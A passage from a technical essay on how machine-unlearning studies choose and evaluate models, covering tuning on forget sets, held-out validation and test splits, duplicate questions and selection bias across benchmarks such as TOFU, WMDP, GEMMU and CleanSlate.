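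This judgement affects the conclusion. The chosen Qwen checkpoints still answered 58% to 69% of the questions without names, and they named Musk in their written reasoning at least 89% of the time. Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning had only hidden the knowledge. But they also followed the runs epoch by epoch and write that the hidden knowledge did disappear at the third epoch of GradDiff, which they call catastrophic collapse. This appears to be the rejected checkpoint in the second row of the table. Its utility perplexity was only slightly higher than the chosen checkpoint's, although its perplexity on the retain data had risen from 19 to 121. A researcher who considered that checkpoint usable would report that GradDiff can remove the knowledge, with some loss of related facts.

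The third step has the same weakness as gradient ascent, because perplexity has no upper limit to stop the rule from choosing an over-forgotten model. For gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, the chosen checkpoint had a forget perplexity of 47.6 billion. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000, the size of that vocabulary, so the chosen checkpoint gave the forgotten answers far lower probability than uniform guessing would. Its utility perplexity rose from 4.7 before unlearning to 57.6, which was within the damage limit, but its accuracy on questions about neighbouring people fell from 100% to 48%.

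### Comparing methods at the same MMLU accuracy

In their WMDP experiments, Koh and colleagues started with StableLM Zephyr 3B, which scored 45.0% on MMLU. They chose a setting for each baseline that brought its MMLU accuracy close to 35% and then compared accuracy on the hazardous questions. The MUSE stopping rule also fixes the level of utility, but sets it to match the retrained model's.

The study also reports accuracy on MMLU, so the selection data appear again in the results. But it uses MMLU only to align the methods, and the result of interest is accuracy on WMDP, which the stated rule doesn't use. Under such a rule, no setting can win through a lucky WMDP score. A slightly more damaged model could pass by chance on MMLU, but MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is only about 0.4 points.

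The match was approximate, with MMLU accuracy in the final table ranging from 34.3% to 36.2%, and the differences on WMDP are often no larger than that. For instance, ETW had 36.5% accuracy on the biology questions and NPO had 37.3%. With 1,273 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the table gives little reason to prefer either method.

The MMLU accuracy at which methods are compared is also a choice. Guessing gives 25%, so a fall from 45% to 35% removes half of the model's accuracy above chance. In the WMDP preprint, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by only 1.5 points. A comparison at 35% alone doesn't show which method is best for a developer who can accept a loss of only one or two points, because the method that forgets most at 35% may not forget most at a smaller loss.

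### Choosing what goes into the forget set

Evaluation results can also influence the choice of forget data, before the first unlearning run. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning still works when the forget texts are incomplete. They hid between 0% and 90% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy on WMDP after unlearning with RMU and NPO. Forgetting stayed about as strong with up to roughly 30% of the tokens hidden, so they made 30% the default for their other experiments.

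One of those experiments used RMU on WMDP again. Accuracy on the hazardous questions was 33.8% with the incomplete texts and 32.3% with the full ones, and Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that unlearning still works when text is missing. But they had picked 30% because the loss on WMDP was small at that level, so the second WMDP result adds little evidence. Their test on MUSE's Harry Potter task is more informative because they had picked the level on a different benchmark. In that test, NPO removed almost all verbatim memorisation with either version of the texts, and the knowledge score on the retain set was 55.3 with the incomplete texts and 57.2 with the full ones.

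Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study how to choose forget data in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. Someone who asks a company to stop its model from reciting a song usually can't list the web pages, quotations and near-copies the model learned it from, so somebody has to turn the request into a forget set. The researchers call this step curation. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers songs and books. It measures whether a model still continues the text named in the request word for word, what it knows about the content, and whether it keeps its general abilities.

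Jha and colleagues found that forget sets built by searching for matching words or exact passages often led to weak suppression. Forget sets from an "evaluation-aware" curator suppressed the requested continuations almost completely, but they also made the model worse on songs and books outside the request, and some models lost general ability.

The term "evaluation-aware" can cover two practices. In the first, a curator knows only that the test will ask for word-for-word continuations, and favours long exact passages without seeing any test item. In the second, the curator looks up the test continuations and adds the matching passages to the forget set, so the unlearning updates use test data. This would be test-set leakage if the study was meant to measure how well suppression extends to passages outside the forget set. It would be less of a problem if the unlearning request covered those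 exact passages, because the text to remove and the text to test would then be the same.

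## The case for tuning on the forget set itself

In an appendix to *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna and colleagues defend using the forget set to choose among models. They write that when the goal is to erase a known set, checking the model on that set and refining it is "a permissible approach to ensure thorough forgetting before deployment". They make this argument for TOFU and MUSE, whose designers specify exactly what the model must forget. The argument is harder to apply to open-ended tasks such as WMDP.

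### Why a forget set differs from an ordinary test set

A researcher who tests an image classifier on 10,000 photos wants to know how well it will do on new photos. The 10,000 are only a sample, so a model chosen for its score on them may do worse later. But when a hospital must remove 400 patient records from a model, it knows from the start which records they are, and it wants to know whether the model has forgotten those 400. A sensible developer would check all of them after every attempt and keep adjusting until the model passed.

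In the formula for selection bias, the bias is proportional to s, the standard deviation of the test errors. If the 400 records are the whole target, the measured score is the true score, so s and the bias are both zero, whether the developer compares three candidates or 270.

Holding back part of the forget set would also conflict with the request. If the hospital kept 40 records out of the unlearning updates to use as validation data, the model might still retain information from them. The hospital could add them back for a final run, but would then have to check the new model on records it had just used for unlearning. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) likewise notes that unlearning has no natural validation set, because the forget set is the data to remove and closely similar data are usually unavailable.

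### How OpenUnlearning tunes each method

Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods a budget of 27 trials, but the grids they list contain 20 combinations each for GradDiff and a method that trains the model to answer "I don't know", 24 for SimNPO, and 27 for each of the other five.

They chose each method's setting by the harmonic mean of a memorisation score M and a utility score U:

$$\text{selection score} = \frac{2MU}{M+U}$$

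Despite its name, M is higher when the model remembers less. It is the harmonic mean of four numbers, each subtracted from one:

- extraction strength;
- exact memorisation, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true tokens before them;
- the probability of a reworded correct answer;
- a version of the truth ratio that rises when the model prefers the correct answer to a false one.

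U combines TOFU's utility score with a fluency score from a classifier that detects gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, neither an unchanged model nor a collapsed one can score highest.

The final results also include a privacy score, which Dorna and colleagues left out of tuning. It measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for a retrained model. The attacks require unseen texts that closely match the forget set, and the comparison requires the retrained model. A developer handling a real request would rarely have either, so they recommend tuning only with measurements available during development.

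Without a retrained model for comparison, the selection score doesn't penalise over-forgetting. The retrained model has an M of 0.31 and a U of 0.99, which gives a selection score of about 0.47. The GradDiff model selected by its hyperparameter search scores 0.87, with an M of 0.97 and a U of 0.79. Yet its privacy score is only 0.003 out of 1, and the ranking of the eight methods changes depending on whether privacy is included. The selection score has this weakness because it treats less memorisation as always better, and error-free forgetting scores would not fix it.

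### Exact strings

Chew and colleagues criticise benchmarks that compute forgetting scores on the examples used for unlearning, but they consider this kind of evaluation "potentially adequate" for credit card numbers and passwords, because the target is one exact string. A card number can't be paraphrased, but a user could ask for it in several ways, so the developer should try several prompts and check each response for the same 16 digits.

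Song lyrics are also exact text, and the CleanSlate benchmark includes a forget set of lyrics that matches the test completely. Jha and colleagues built this evaluation-aware forget set from every test passage in 50 requested works. Each passage had a 100-character prompt and the 100 characters that follow. They counted a passage as extractable if the model assigned the exact continuation a probability of at least one in a thousand. After unlearning with SimNPO, the number of extractable passages from the requested works fell by an average of 99.4% across six models.

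That figure is accurate for the passages in the request, but the number of extractable passages from *other* songs and books also fell, by 86.3%. Llama-3.1-8B lost every extractable passage in both groups, which would have looked like a perfect result to a developer who checked only the forget set. Some companies might not mind if their model recites fewer lyrics, but the benchmark requires selective removal, and the forgetting score doesn't measure whether a method achieved it.

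### Facts that a user can ask about in many ways

The argument is weaker when the request is to forget a fact. There are many ways to ask where someone was born, and TOFU's questions use only a few of them. The 400 questions are a sample from a larger target, so s is no longer zero, and the model may still answer when a question is worded differently. Dorna and colleagues partly accept this, since they tested on paraphrased questions instead.

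Images vary even more than text. Chew and colleagues give the example of Tokyo Tower, which can appear from any angle, against any background and in any style. A model that fails to recognise the tower in the forget set's photos may still recognise it in a new one. They found larger gaps between forget-set and new examples with images than with text alone.

*The Erasure Illusion* considers the objection that forgetting the listed examples is enough because the request covers nothing more. It answers that the model could still keep and use similar knowledge, which would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Which view is right depends on what the requester wants. A publisher may only want a model to stop reciting a passage, but a patient who asks a hospital to remove her diagnosis would not be satisfied if a reworded question still revealed it.

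### When the request doesn't match what the model knows

The argument also assumes that the forget set contains what the model needs to forget. People who ask for deletion usually can't see what a model has memorised, so they may leave some facts out and include others that the model never learned. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested both mistakes on 20 TOFU authors. For each author, they trained the model on ten facts and then requested the removal of only five. In a second experiment, the request also included five facts about each author that the model had never seen. They used gradient ascent for unlearning and measured the probability of the correct answers:

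| Facts tested | Before unlearning | After 60 steps, known facts requested | After 60 steps, unknown facts also requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first experiment, the probability of the omitted facts fell only slightly more than that of facts about other authors. Kim and colleagues conclude that this decline was general damage to the model and that the forgetting had not spread to other facts about the same people. Under a selection rule based on the requested facts, the run would count as a success no matter how many omitted facts the model could still reveal.

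Adding unknown facts to the request barely changed how much the model forgot of the facts it knew, but it did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. A forgetting score wouldn't reveal that the request included unknown facts, because a model already does badly on facts it never learned. Plain gradient ascent has no retain loss, so the damage may be smaller with other methods. Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. They prompt the model repeatedly about a person, check which claims it repeats consistently, and turn those into questions.

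### The retain questions are still a sample

A developer can list what a model should forget, but not everything it should keep. TOFU's utility questions therefore cover only a sample of what the model should still know. Even if the forget set is a complete target, the utility questions are ordinary test data, and choosing the candidate with the best score on them biases that score.

A developer still has to check for damage during tuning, since selecting for forgetting alone could yield a model that produces gibberish. This becomes a problem when the developer uses the same questions to compute the reported utility score. Dorna and colleagues include utility in their selection score and report it in their results, and they describe no separate set of questions for tuning.

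The utility score matters most when several candidates forget equally well. Jha and colleagues compared SimNPO with UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own earlier predictions, but with less confidence in the answers it should forget. They tested both methods on three models with the same evaluation-aware forget sets. Both removed every extractable passage from the requested works, but average performance on six general benchmarks fell by 5.1 percentage points with SimNPO and rose by 0.1 with UNDIAL.

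If many configurations tie on forgetting in this way, a combined rule picks the one with the highest utility score, so all of the selection bias is in that score. Developers can avoid this by reserving some utility questions for the final report. Holding these questions back doesn't leave part of a deletion request unfulfilled, because nobody has asked for their answers to be forgotten.

### A developer's check and a comparison of methods

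Dorna and colleagues' argument best fits a developer who has one deletion request and must decide whether one model is ready for release. The developer can try as many settings as necessary and doesn't need to know whether another method would have worked better with the same effort.

Even this developer can keep some evidence out of tuning. Dorna and colleagues recommend two stress tests as a final audit before deployment. One compresses the model, and the other briefly trains it on the forget set again to see whether the knowledge returns unusually fast. These tests require access to the model's weights and extra computation, so Dorna and colleagues leave them out of routine evaluation. This also keeps the results from influencing the choice of model, provided the developer doesn't go back and tune until the model passes.

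A researcher comparing methods wants to know which one will work better on the next request. TOFU's 20 forgotten authors are a sample of possible requests, even if the 400 questions fully cover this request. A method may come first because one of its 27 settings happens to suit these authors. If developers will tune on every new forget set, the researcher can do the same, but one forget set gives only one observation. The researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the tuning, on several forget sets to learn which method usually does better.

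The researcher also has to tune each competing method separately, because using the same learning rate for all of them can reverse their ranking. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL Min, a form of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. RMU was clearly better at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but KL Min was far ahead at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In slides for NeurIPS, Dorna and colleagues call the ranking of methods "highly variable" and say it depends heavily on tuning. A developer who already uses KL Min only needs to find a learning rate that works for it.

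A study can tune on the forget set and still report scores on other data. In their GEMMU benchmark, Chew and colleagues used five images of each concept for unlearning and kept ten others for testing. They scored every configuration and checkpoint by average performance on the retain set minus average performance on the forget set, using only the training images and their questions. They then reported results on the test images, with reworded questions. This rule could still select a model that had learned to fail only on the five training images, but the test scores would then show this. Chew and colleagues thought five images were too few to split further, and they recommend a separate validation set for benchmarks with more images.

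Dorna and colleagues write that whether the metrics used for selection must differ from those on a leaderboard "remains unanswered". They raise the issue while criticising a comparison by Qizhou Wang and colleagues, which chose models by extraction strength, and they acknowledge that their own benchmark shares these limitations to a smaller degree. They use its memorisation and utility scores for both tuning and reporting, and exclude only the privacy score from tuning. They have released the unlearned models from the study so that other researchers can work on fairer evaluations.

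## The case for separate training, validation and test data

Most claims about forgetting cover more than the questions in the forget set. When a study reports that a model no longer knows about an author or a building, readers expect the model to fail on questions they come up with themselves. The forget set contains a few such questions, and the unlearning updates directly lower the model's score on them. A low score on the forget set may therefore be weak evidence that the model would fail on other questions.

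Researchers test image classifiers on photos that weren't used in training. Chew and colleagues argue that unlearning needs the same separation for both the forget data and the retain data. Otherwise, a model may learn to fail on the particular forget examples and succeed on the particular retain examples it was trained on, which makes both scores look better than they should. Adding a general benchmark such as MMLU doesn't solve the problem, because the two main scores still come from the training examples.

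### Three kinds of held-out forget data

Suppose that a forget set contains the question "Where was Nikolai Abilov born?", about one of TOFU's fictitious authors. A researcher could hold out three kinds of data:

| Held-out data | Example | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings of the same fact | "Which city is Abilov's birthplace?" | Whether the model has forgotten the fact or only stopped answering one phrasing |
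| Other facts on the same subject | "What genre does Abilov write in?" | Whether forgetting extends beyond the listed facts |
| Separate deletion requests | Questions about another author, after a new run that targets that author | Whether the same settings work on the next request |

Testing with reworded questions suits almost any request to forget a fact. How to judge results on facts outside the unlearning data depends on what the request covers. If it covers everything about the author Abilov, a model that can still name his genre has failed. If it lists only ten facts, the model should keep the others. When the target is knowledge of bioweapons, facts outside the unlearning data are the main test, because the developer can't list everything the model has learned about the subject.

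Each forget request needs its own unlearning run. A model that has unlearned one TOFU author, such as Abilov, should still remember the others, so questions about them belong in the retain data. To use a second author as held-out forget data, the researcher has to return to the original model and unlearn that author with the same settings. A split by author can therefore show whether settings carry over between requests, but it can't measure how far forgetting spreads from one request.

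Results can vary a lot between requests, especially small ones. *RULER* (2026) repeated its experiments with five additional forget sets for each combination of dataset and forget-set size. The standard deviation of one of its scores across these sets reached 0.112 for forget sets of at most 12 examples, but was at most 0.015 for those of 1,000 or more. *RULER* notes that individual requests under European privacy law can involve 12 or fewer examples.

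Some targets have no held-out forget data of the first two kinds. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, tests the model on new images of a class when it must forget the whole class, but on the forgotten images themselves when it must forget a random sample of training images. A new photo of a dog can't replace a deleted one in the second test, because the model should still recognise dogs.

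### Small changes to the questions

In 2024, changes to the questions in popular benchmarks showed that apparent forgetting could be limited to a narrow range of questions. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary questions in the same language and subject area as the benchmark and did not try to trick the model.

On TOFU, they combined a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in a single prompt. The retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. ECO, one of the unlearning methods, uses a classifier to recognise forget questions and then corrupts the model's input. In one example, it answered both questions correctly, revealing the forgotten author's name. More often it treated the whole prompt as a forget question and refused, as did a model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors. Both methods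 had done well on the retained questions when these were asked alone.

One test on WMDP changed the retain questions by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used for unlearning. The right answer was still among the options, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. The model unlearned with RMU had shown almost no damage on the standard MMLU questions, but its accuracy fell by 28% on the changed ones, to nearly the level of random guessing.

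Holding out more questions in the same format would not have caught every fault. To prepare ECO for WMDP, its developers trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions rather than the texts supplied for unlearning. The evaluation software puts a phrase naming the subject before every question, and the names of many retain subjects contain the word "college", as in "college biology". Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier relied on this phrase and was right only 37% of the time without it, which is worse than chance. New questions from the same software would also have included the phrase, so ECO would have passed a test that used them.

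They also trained their own classifier on half of the multiple-choice questions. On the other half, it lowered biology accuracy to 31.7%, about the same as RMU. When they trained it on WMDP's articles instead, it couldn't distinguish forget questions from retain questions. They recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and hold back questions in formats unseen by developers.

Thaker and colleagues tested only a few methods, using changes they expected to expose a weakness. Their results show that a method can score well on a benchmark and still have these faults, but not how often forgetting fails on new questions.

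### GEMMU and the gap between training and test images

The GEMMU benchmark, which Chew and colleagues released in October 2026, has this separation built in. It covers 139 real concepts that models learned during pretraining: people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each concept belongs entirely to the forget side or the retain side. The unlearning method gets five images of each concept, and the test uses ten others.

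Some GEMMU questions come with an image, and others name the concept in text. Both types include multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. The test also rewords the questions. For example, one version asks in which country you can find Berlin Cathedral, and the other asks what country it is located in. GEMMU therefore tests new images and new wordings of the same facts. It doesn't test whether forgetting spreads to other facts about a concept.

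Chew and colleagues ran nine methods on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They chose settings and checkpoints by the mean retain score minus the mean forget score on the training data. Each mean covered the three question formats, with and without images. For gradient ascent, four learning rates and eight epochs gave 32 candidates for each of the four categories of concept. For each configuration, they took the best epoch in each category and averaged the four scores, then kept the configuration with the highest average.

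In Chew and colleagues' plots, accuracy on the training examples is well below test accuracy on the forget side and above it on the retain side. Scores on the training examples therefore exaggerate both forgetting and retention. The gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for questions with images than for text-only questions, even with the same concepts and training settings. The plots show selected runs, and Chew and colleagues don't report an average gap for the nine methods.

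The final test scores do cover every method. These are averages of the six published scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Model | Forget side, test | Retain side, test |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 60.6 | 56.8 |
| GradDiff | 1.7 | 62.6 |
| IDK (trains the model to say it doesn't know) | 36.6 | 71.0 |
| KL Min | 23.6 | 57.6 |
| SCRUB (moves predictions away from the original model's on the forget set) | 36.6 | 67.8 |
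| RMU | 33.3 | 51.2 |
| MANU (removes neurons) | 42.0 | 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.2 | 36.3 |

GradDiff came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, although it is one of the oldest methods in the comparison. MANU, which had beaten it on an earlier benchmark, came sixth on LLaVA and fifth on Qwen. The held-out images may not be the reason for the change in ranking, because GEMMU also tunes each method separately, and the learning rate alone can reverse a ranking. GEMMU also uses knowledge from pretraining, which unlearning removed much more slowly in its experiments than facts added by fine-tuning.

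Testing the model separately with image and text questions exposed another fault. With RMU on Qwen, multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten concepts fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question included an image, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when it named the concept in text. The model had lost the link between the picture and the concept but kept the facts about the concept.

Three methods score well above the original model in the retain column, which is meant to measure what a model has kept. With IDK, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions with images rose from 40.4% to 87.8%. These gains probably occur because the retain test asks for the same facts as the retain training questions, so a method that trains on those questions teaches the model the answers. To measure damage to other knowledge, the benchmark would also need to test retained concepts that the method never trains on.

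### What selection on training data misses

GEMMU's selection rule avoids test-set leakage, but it can favour checkpoints that have over-fitted. Suppose two checkpoints have the same retain scores. After four epochs, the model correctly answers 10% of the forget questions with training images and 25% with new images. After eight epochs, the figures are 2% and 30%. The rule picks the later checkpoint, even though it has forgotten less.

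The reported test score is still a fair estimate for the selected model, but a better model may have been available. The performance lost this way can also differ between methods. If one method overfits to the five images more than another, the rule will choose worse checkpoints for it, and the final ranking will partly reflect how well each method's training scores predict its test scores.

Chew and colleagues thought five training images were too few to split, but they could have taken validation images from the ten test images instead. Using three for validation would leave seven for testing. If each image gave an independent result, the standard error would rise by about 20%, a factor of √(10/7). The real increase would be smaller, because images of the same concept tend to give similar results.

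### Two studies that use validation data

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, hold out validation questions to tune Model State Arithmetic (MSA) and the methods they compare it with. MSA uses an old checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. It fine-tunes that checkpoint on the forget set, records how the weights change, and subtracts a multiple of this change from the final model. It can also add the change from fine-tuning on retain data:

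$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{final}} - \alpha\,(\theta_f - \theta_0) + \beta\,(\theta_r - \theta_0)$$

Here θ₀ is the old checkpoint, and θ_f and θ_r are that checkpoint after fine-tuning on the forget data and the retain data, respectively. The researcher has to choose α and β.

Rezaei and colleagues put 15% of the TOFU evaluation questions in a validation set and the other 85% in a test set. They chose settings by a weighted geometric mean:

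$$\text{score} = \left[\,U^2 \cdot A_{\text{forget}} \cdot A_{\text{recover}}^2 \cdot A_{\text{retain}} \cdot (1-ES)^2\,\right]^{1/8}$$

U is utility and ES is extraction strength. For the three accuracies, GPT-4o compares the model's answer with several candidates and picks the closest. A_forget is the share of forget questions where the closest candidate isn't the true answer, and A_recover is the share where it is the retrained model's answer. A_retain is the share of retain questions where the closest candidate is either the true answer or the retrained model's answer. Computing the score therefore requires a retrained model. On a one-billion-parameter model, the search covered 25 settings for MSA and 60 combinations of setting and epoch for most of the other methods, so MSA didn't benefit from a larger search.

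On the forget10 task with OLMo-2-7B, MSA had an A_forget of 0.84 and an A_recover of 0.42, compared with 0.71 and 0.30 for NPO. RMU had a higher A_forget (0.92), but its A_recover was only 0.08 because it often refused to answer.

This split protects against lucky scores, but it doesn't test new wordings, because the validation and test questions both come from the TOFU forget questions that the unlearning methods train on. Rezaei and colleagues separate the data more cleanly on RESTOR, a benchmark in which a model is trained on documents with false claims about well-known people and things, and unlearning must then restore its earlier knowledge. The unlearning methods use the documents, while 1,051 separate questions test the result, with 10% of them held out for validation. MSA raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 44.3% to 64.0%, close to the 64.8% of a model never trained on the documents.

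A 15% validation set can be tiny. TOFU's smallest task, forget01, has 40 forget questions, so 15% of them is six. A single answer then changes the validation accuracy by about 17 percentage points, and the researchers were choosing among up to 60 candidates.

The published TOFU results also appear to include the validation questions. On forget01, the highest A_forget is 0.68. The results table gives other methods' scores as percentages of the best one, including 96.3%, 92.6% and 88.9%. These match 26/27, 25/27 and 24/27, so the best method probably succeeded on 27 questions. That is 0.675 of all 40 questions, which rounds to the published 0.68, but 0.79 of the 34 test questions.

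Including them brings back part of the selection bias. Let s be the standard deviation of the test error on the full set, and let w be the share of questions used for selection. The error on that share has standard deviation s/√w, so the bias there is s·m_k/√w, where m_k is the factor for *k* equally good candidates. These questions make up a share w of the final score, which leaves a bias of

$$w \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{w}} \cdot m_k = \sqrt{w}\; s\, m_k.$$

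If 15% of the questions are used for validation (w = 0.15) and the final score still includes them, the score keeps 39% of the bias that would come from selecting on every question. For 27 candidates with 30% accuracy on 400 questions, the bias is 1.8 percentage points instead of 4.6. Leaving the validation questions out of the final score removes this bias.

Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unbranding*, use validation data that look more like the final test. They want a model to stop naming a brand such as Coca-Cola, and to stop describing it by its slogans or design (its "trade dress"), while it can still talk about soft drinks. For each of 20 brands, they tuned gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO over five learning rates and one to eight epochs, or 40 settings per method. The validation set for a brand contains:

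- 40 forget prompts, of which 20 have the same format as the training prompts, 10 come from five other categories in the final test, and 10 describe everyday scenes;
- 100 general instructions that the model should still follow;
- 20 questions about world facts.

An AI judge scored the answers. The researchers rejected any setting whose answer quality fell below 4.5 out of 5 on any of the three parts, and then maximised

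$$S = 0.25\,(1-B) + 0.25\,(1-D) + 0.3\,R + 0.2\,W,$$

where B and D are the shares of answers that reveal the brand by name and by trade dress, and R and W are accuracy on the retain and world-fact questions. If every setting failed the quality floor, they took the three with the highest quality and chose the one with the best S. They then ran the selected models on the full test, which has 5,378 prompts in its core part alone.

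Because the validation prompts cover several formats, a setting that works only on the training format should score worse on them. But 40 prompts give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of 7.9 percentage points if half of the answers name the brand. The validation set also differs from the test because its ten scenes suit a whole product category, while the final test excludes such prompts from the target-brand score.

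The quality floor may have affected the main result more than the noise did. Ożóg and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods can't solve the task. With NPO, for example, Llama-3.1-8B named the target brand in 50.8% of answers, compared with 50.5% before unlearning. Their own method, MUTE, searches for a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) and reduced the rate to 1.2%. But MUTE didn't have to meet the quality floor of 4.5. The original Mistral-7B scored only 4.54 for quality in the final test, and with MUTE it scored 4.12. An unlearning setting that lowered quality that much would probably have failed the floor. MUTE's advantage on Llama is harder to explain this way, because Llama scored 4.68 for quality with MUTE.

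The study also offers some evidence that a larger gain on the data used for selection may not carry over to every held-out measure. MUTE chooses its prompts on training data. In a test with five brands, one version of its search improved the training score by 0.0156 on average and another by 0.0114. On the held-out test, the version with the larger training gain named the target brand less often (5.75% of answers compared with 6.27%), but it revealed trade dress slightly more often and answered fewer world-fact questions correctly.

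### Duplicates between splits

A split does little good if the same question appears in both parts. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) reports this problem in MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. MMBench repeats each question with its options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions, or about 3.7 copies of each.

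Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 rows at random and puts 100 in the forget set and 900 in the retain set. Each forget question has about 2.7 other copies, and each copy has a 900/4,376 chance of landing in the retain set. The chance that at least one does is about 1 − 0.794^2.7, or 46%. This agrees with Khan and colleagues, who found that a random split puts copies of about half the forget questions in the retain set. A method with a retain loss then trains the model to answer questions it is supposed to forget, and the retrained model learns them too.

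They removed duplicates by comparing the question text, the options in sorted order and a small greyscale copy of the image. Without sorting, a plain text comparison would count the same question with reordered options as a new question.

Whether two examples count as duplicates depends on the claim being tested. To test new wordings, the training and test data must share facts but not sentences. To test other facts, a researcher must also remove paraphrases and answers that reveal those facts. In TOFU, one question asks who was born in Astana on a certain date, and the answer gives both Abilov's name and his genre. If that question and answer are in the training data, a question about his genre doesn't test an unseen fact. Ożóg and colleagues made sure that no prompt text appears in two splits, but two wordings of one question can still fall in different splits. This is acceptable because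 they want to test the same brand knowledge in several formats.

Khan and colleagues also used reordered options as held-out data, and the results depended on how the models had learned the material. After standard fine-tuning, LLaVA answered 99% of the MMBench forget questions correctly with the options in their original order but only 88% with the options rotated, because it had partly memorised particular versions of the questions. In this setup, the unlearned models showed no sign of hidden knowledge when the options were rotated.

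They then trained LLaVA on several option orders, so that it had to learn the content. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models now got 25% of their apparently forgotten questions right in every new order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%. Testing in a new format can therefore reveal a large failure on one dataset and almost none on another, and a researcher can't know which to expect without running the test.

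### Splitting TOFU's forget10

The forget10 task has 20 authors with 20 questions each. The table below shows three ways to divide these 400 questions, and the original practice of using all of them for training, validation and testing. The last column gives the standard error of the test score when true accuracy is 30%.

| Split | Training | Validation | Test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
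| None | 400 questions | The same 400 | The same 400 | 2.3 points |
| By wording | 400 questions | New wordings of 100 | New wordings of the other 300 | 2.6 points |
| By fact | 240 questions | 60 other questions | 100 other questions | 4.6 points |
| By author | All questions for each request | 10 authors, 200 questions | 10 other authors, 200 questions | 3.2 points or more |

The split by wording keeps every fact in the unlearning updates, so the updates cover the whole request. The researcher rewords five questions per author for validation and the other 15 for the test. The two sets need different facts because a candidate that happens to do well on a fact in one wording is likely to do well on it in another. Writing some test questions in a new format would also check for the kind of fault that Thaker and colleagues found.

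This split makes the test score only slightly less precise, raising its standard error from 2.3 to 2.6 points, and it removes a selection bias of up to 4.6 points for 27 equally good candidates. Assuming independent errors, the test scores of two methods must differ by about 7.3 points, instead of 6.4, to distinguish the methods at the usual 95% level. The choice of candidate also becomes noisier, because a score on 100 validation questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. The researcher may therefore pick a slightly worse candidate, but the test score will be a fair estimate of how that candidate performs.

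The split by fact uses 12 questions per author for training, three for validation and five for the test. It suits a request to forget everything about these authors, but it is much less precise. The 100 test questions can distinguish two methods only if they differ by at least about 12.7 points. The researcher also has to check the training answers for facts that appear in the test, such as Abilov's genre.

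For the split by author, the researcher tries each configuration on ten authors, picks one, and then applies it to the other ten, starting again from the original model. Making the two groups the same size keeps the number of gradient steps per epoch the same. The table's figure of 3.2 points treats the 200 test questions as independent, but questions about one author may succeed or fail together. If *m* questions per author have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

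$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(m-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With 20 questions per author and a correlation of only 0.1, the expression in the last brackets is 2.9 and the standard error rises to 5.5 points. Adding questions about the same ten authors would reduce the standard error much less than adding authors.

With TOFU, the researcher can avoid this loss by using 20 of the 180 authors outside forget10 as a practice request. The tuning runs unlearn those 20, and the final run starts from the original model and unlearns the 20 in forget10, so all 400 forget questions remain available for the test. The practice authors go back into the retain set for the final run, but their questions shouldn't count towards the final utility score, because they have already influenced the choice of settings. Setting aside the 400 questions about the practice authors and another 400 for the final test still leaves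 2,800 of the 3,600 retain questions for training.

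## Whether a retrained model may guide the choice

Separate validation and test data keep chance from inflating the reported score, but a selection rule also needs a target for how much the model should forget. Many rules treat lower accuracy on the forget set as always better, so they can pick a model that has forgotten too much. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the candidate closest to a retrained model.

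Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, define successful unlearning as closeness to retraining. They organised the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where entrants had to make a classifier that estimates age from photos forget some of the people it had trained on. A retrained model still classified 85.6% of the forgotten photos correctly, because it had learned to judge age from other faces. If one candidate classifies 80% of these photos correctly and another 40%, minimising forget accuracy would select the second, while minimising the distance from the retrained model would select the first. The first is also safer for privacy, because unusually poor performance on someone's photos can reveal that the model unlearned them.

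Whether a retrained model is the right target depends on the purpose of unlearning. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) want the forget error to match the retrained model's when the goal is privacy, but to be as high as possible when the goal is to remove a harmful bias, because the forget labels then represent behaviour that the model should never show. A score based on distance from the retrained model would penalise that higher error.

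Tuning against a retrained model also has a practical problem. A developer who has that model can deploy it instead of unlearning, and a developer without it can't repeat the tuning behind the published score. Dorna and colleagues left their privacy score out of tuning partly for this reason.

This objection to using a retrained model is separate from test-set leakage. Researchers can compare candidates with a retrained model using only validation data, and they can also leak test data by choosing on test scores without a retrained model.

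### The stopping rule from MUSE

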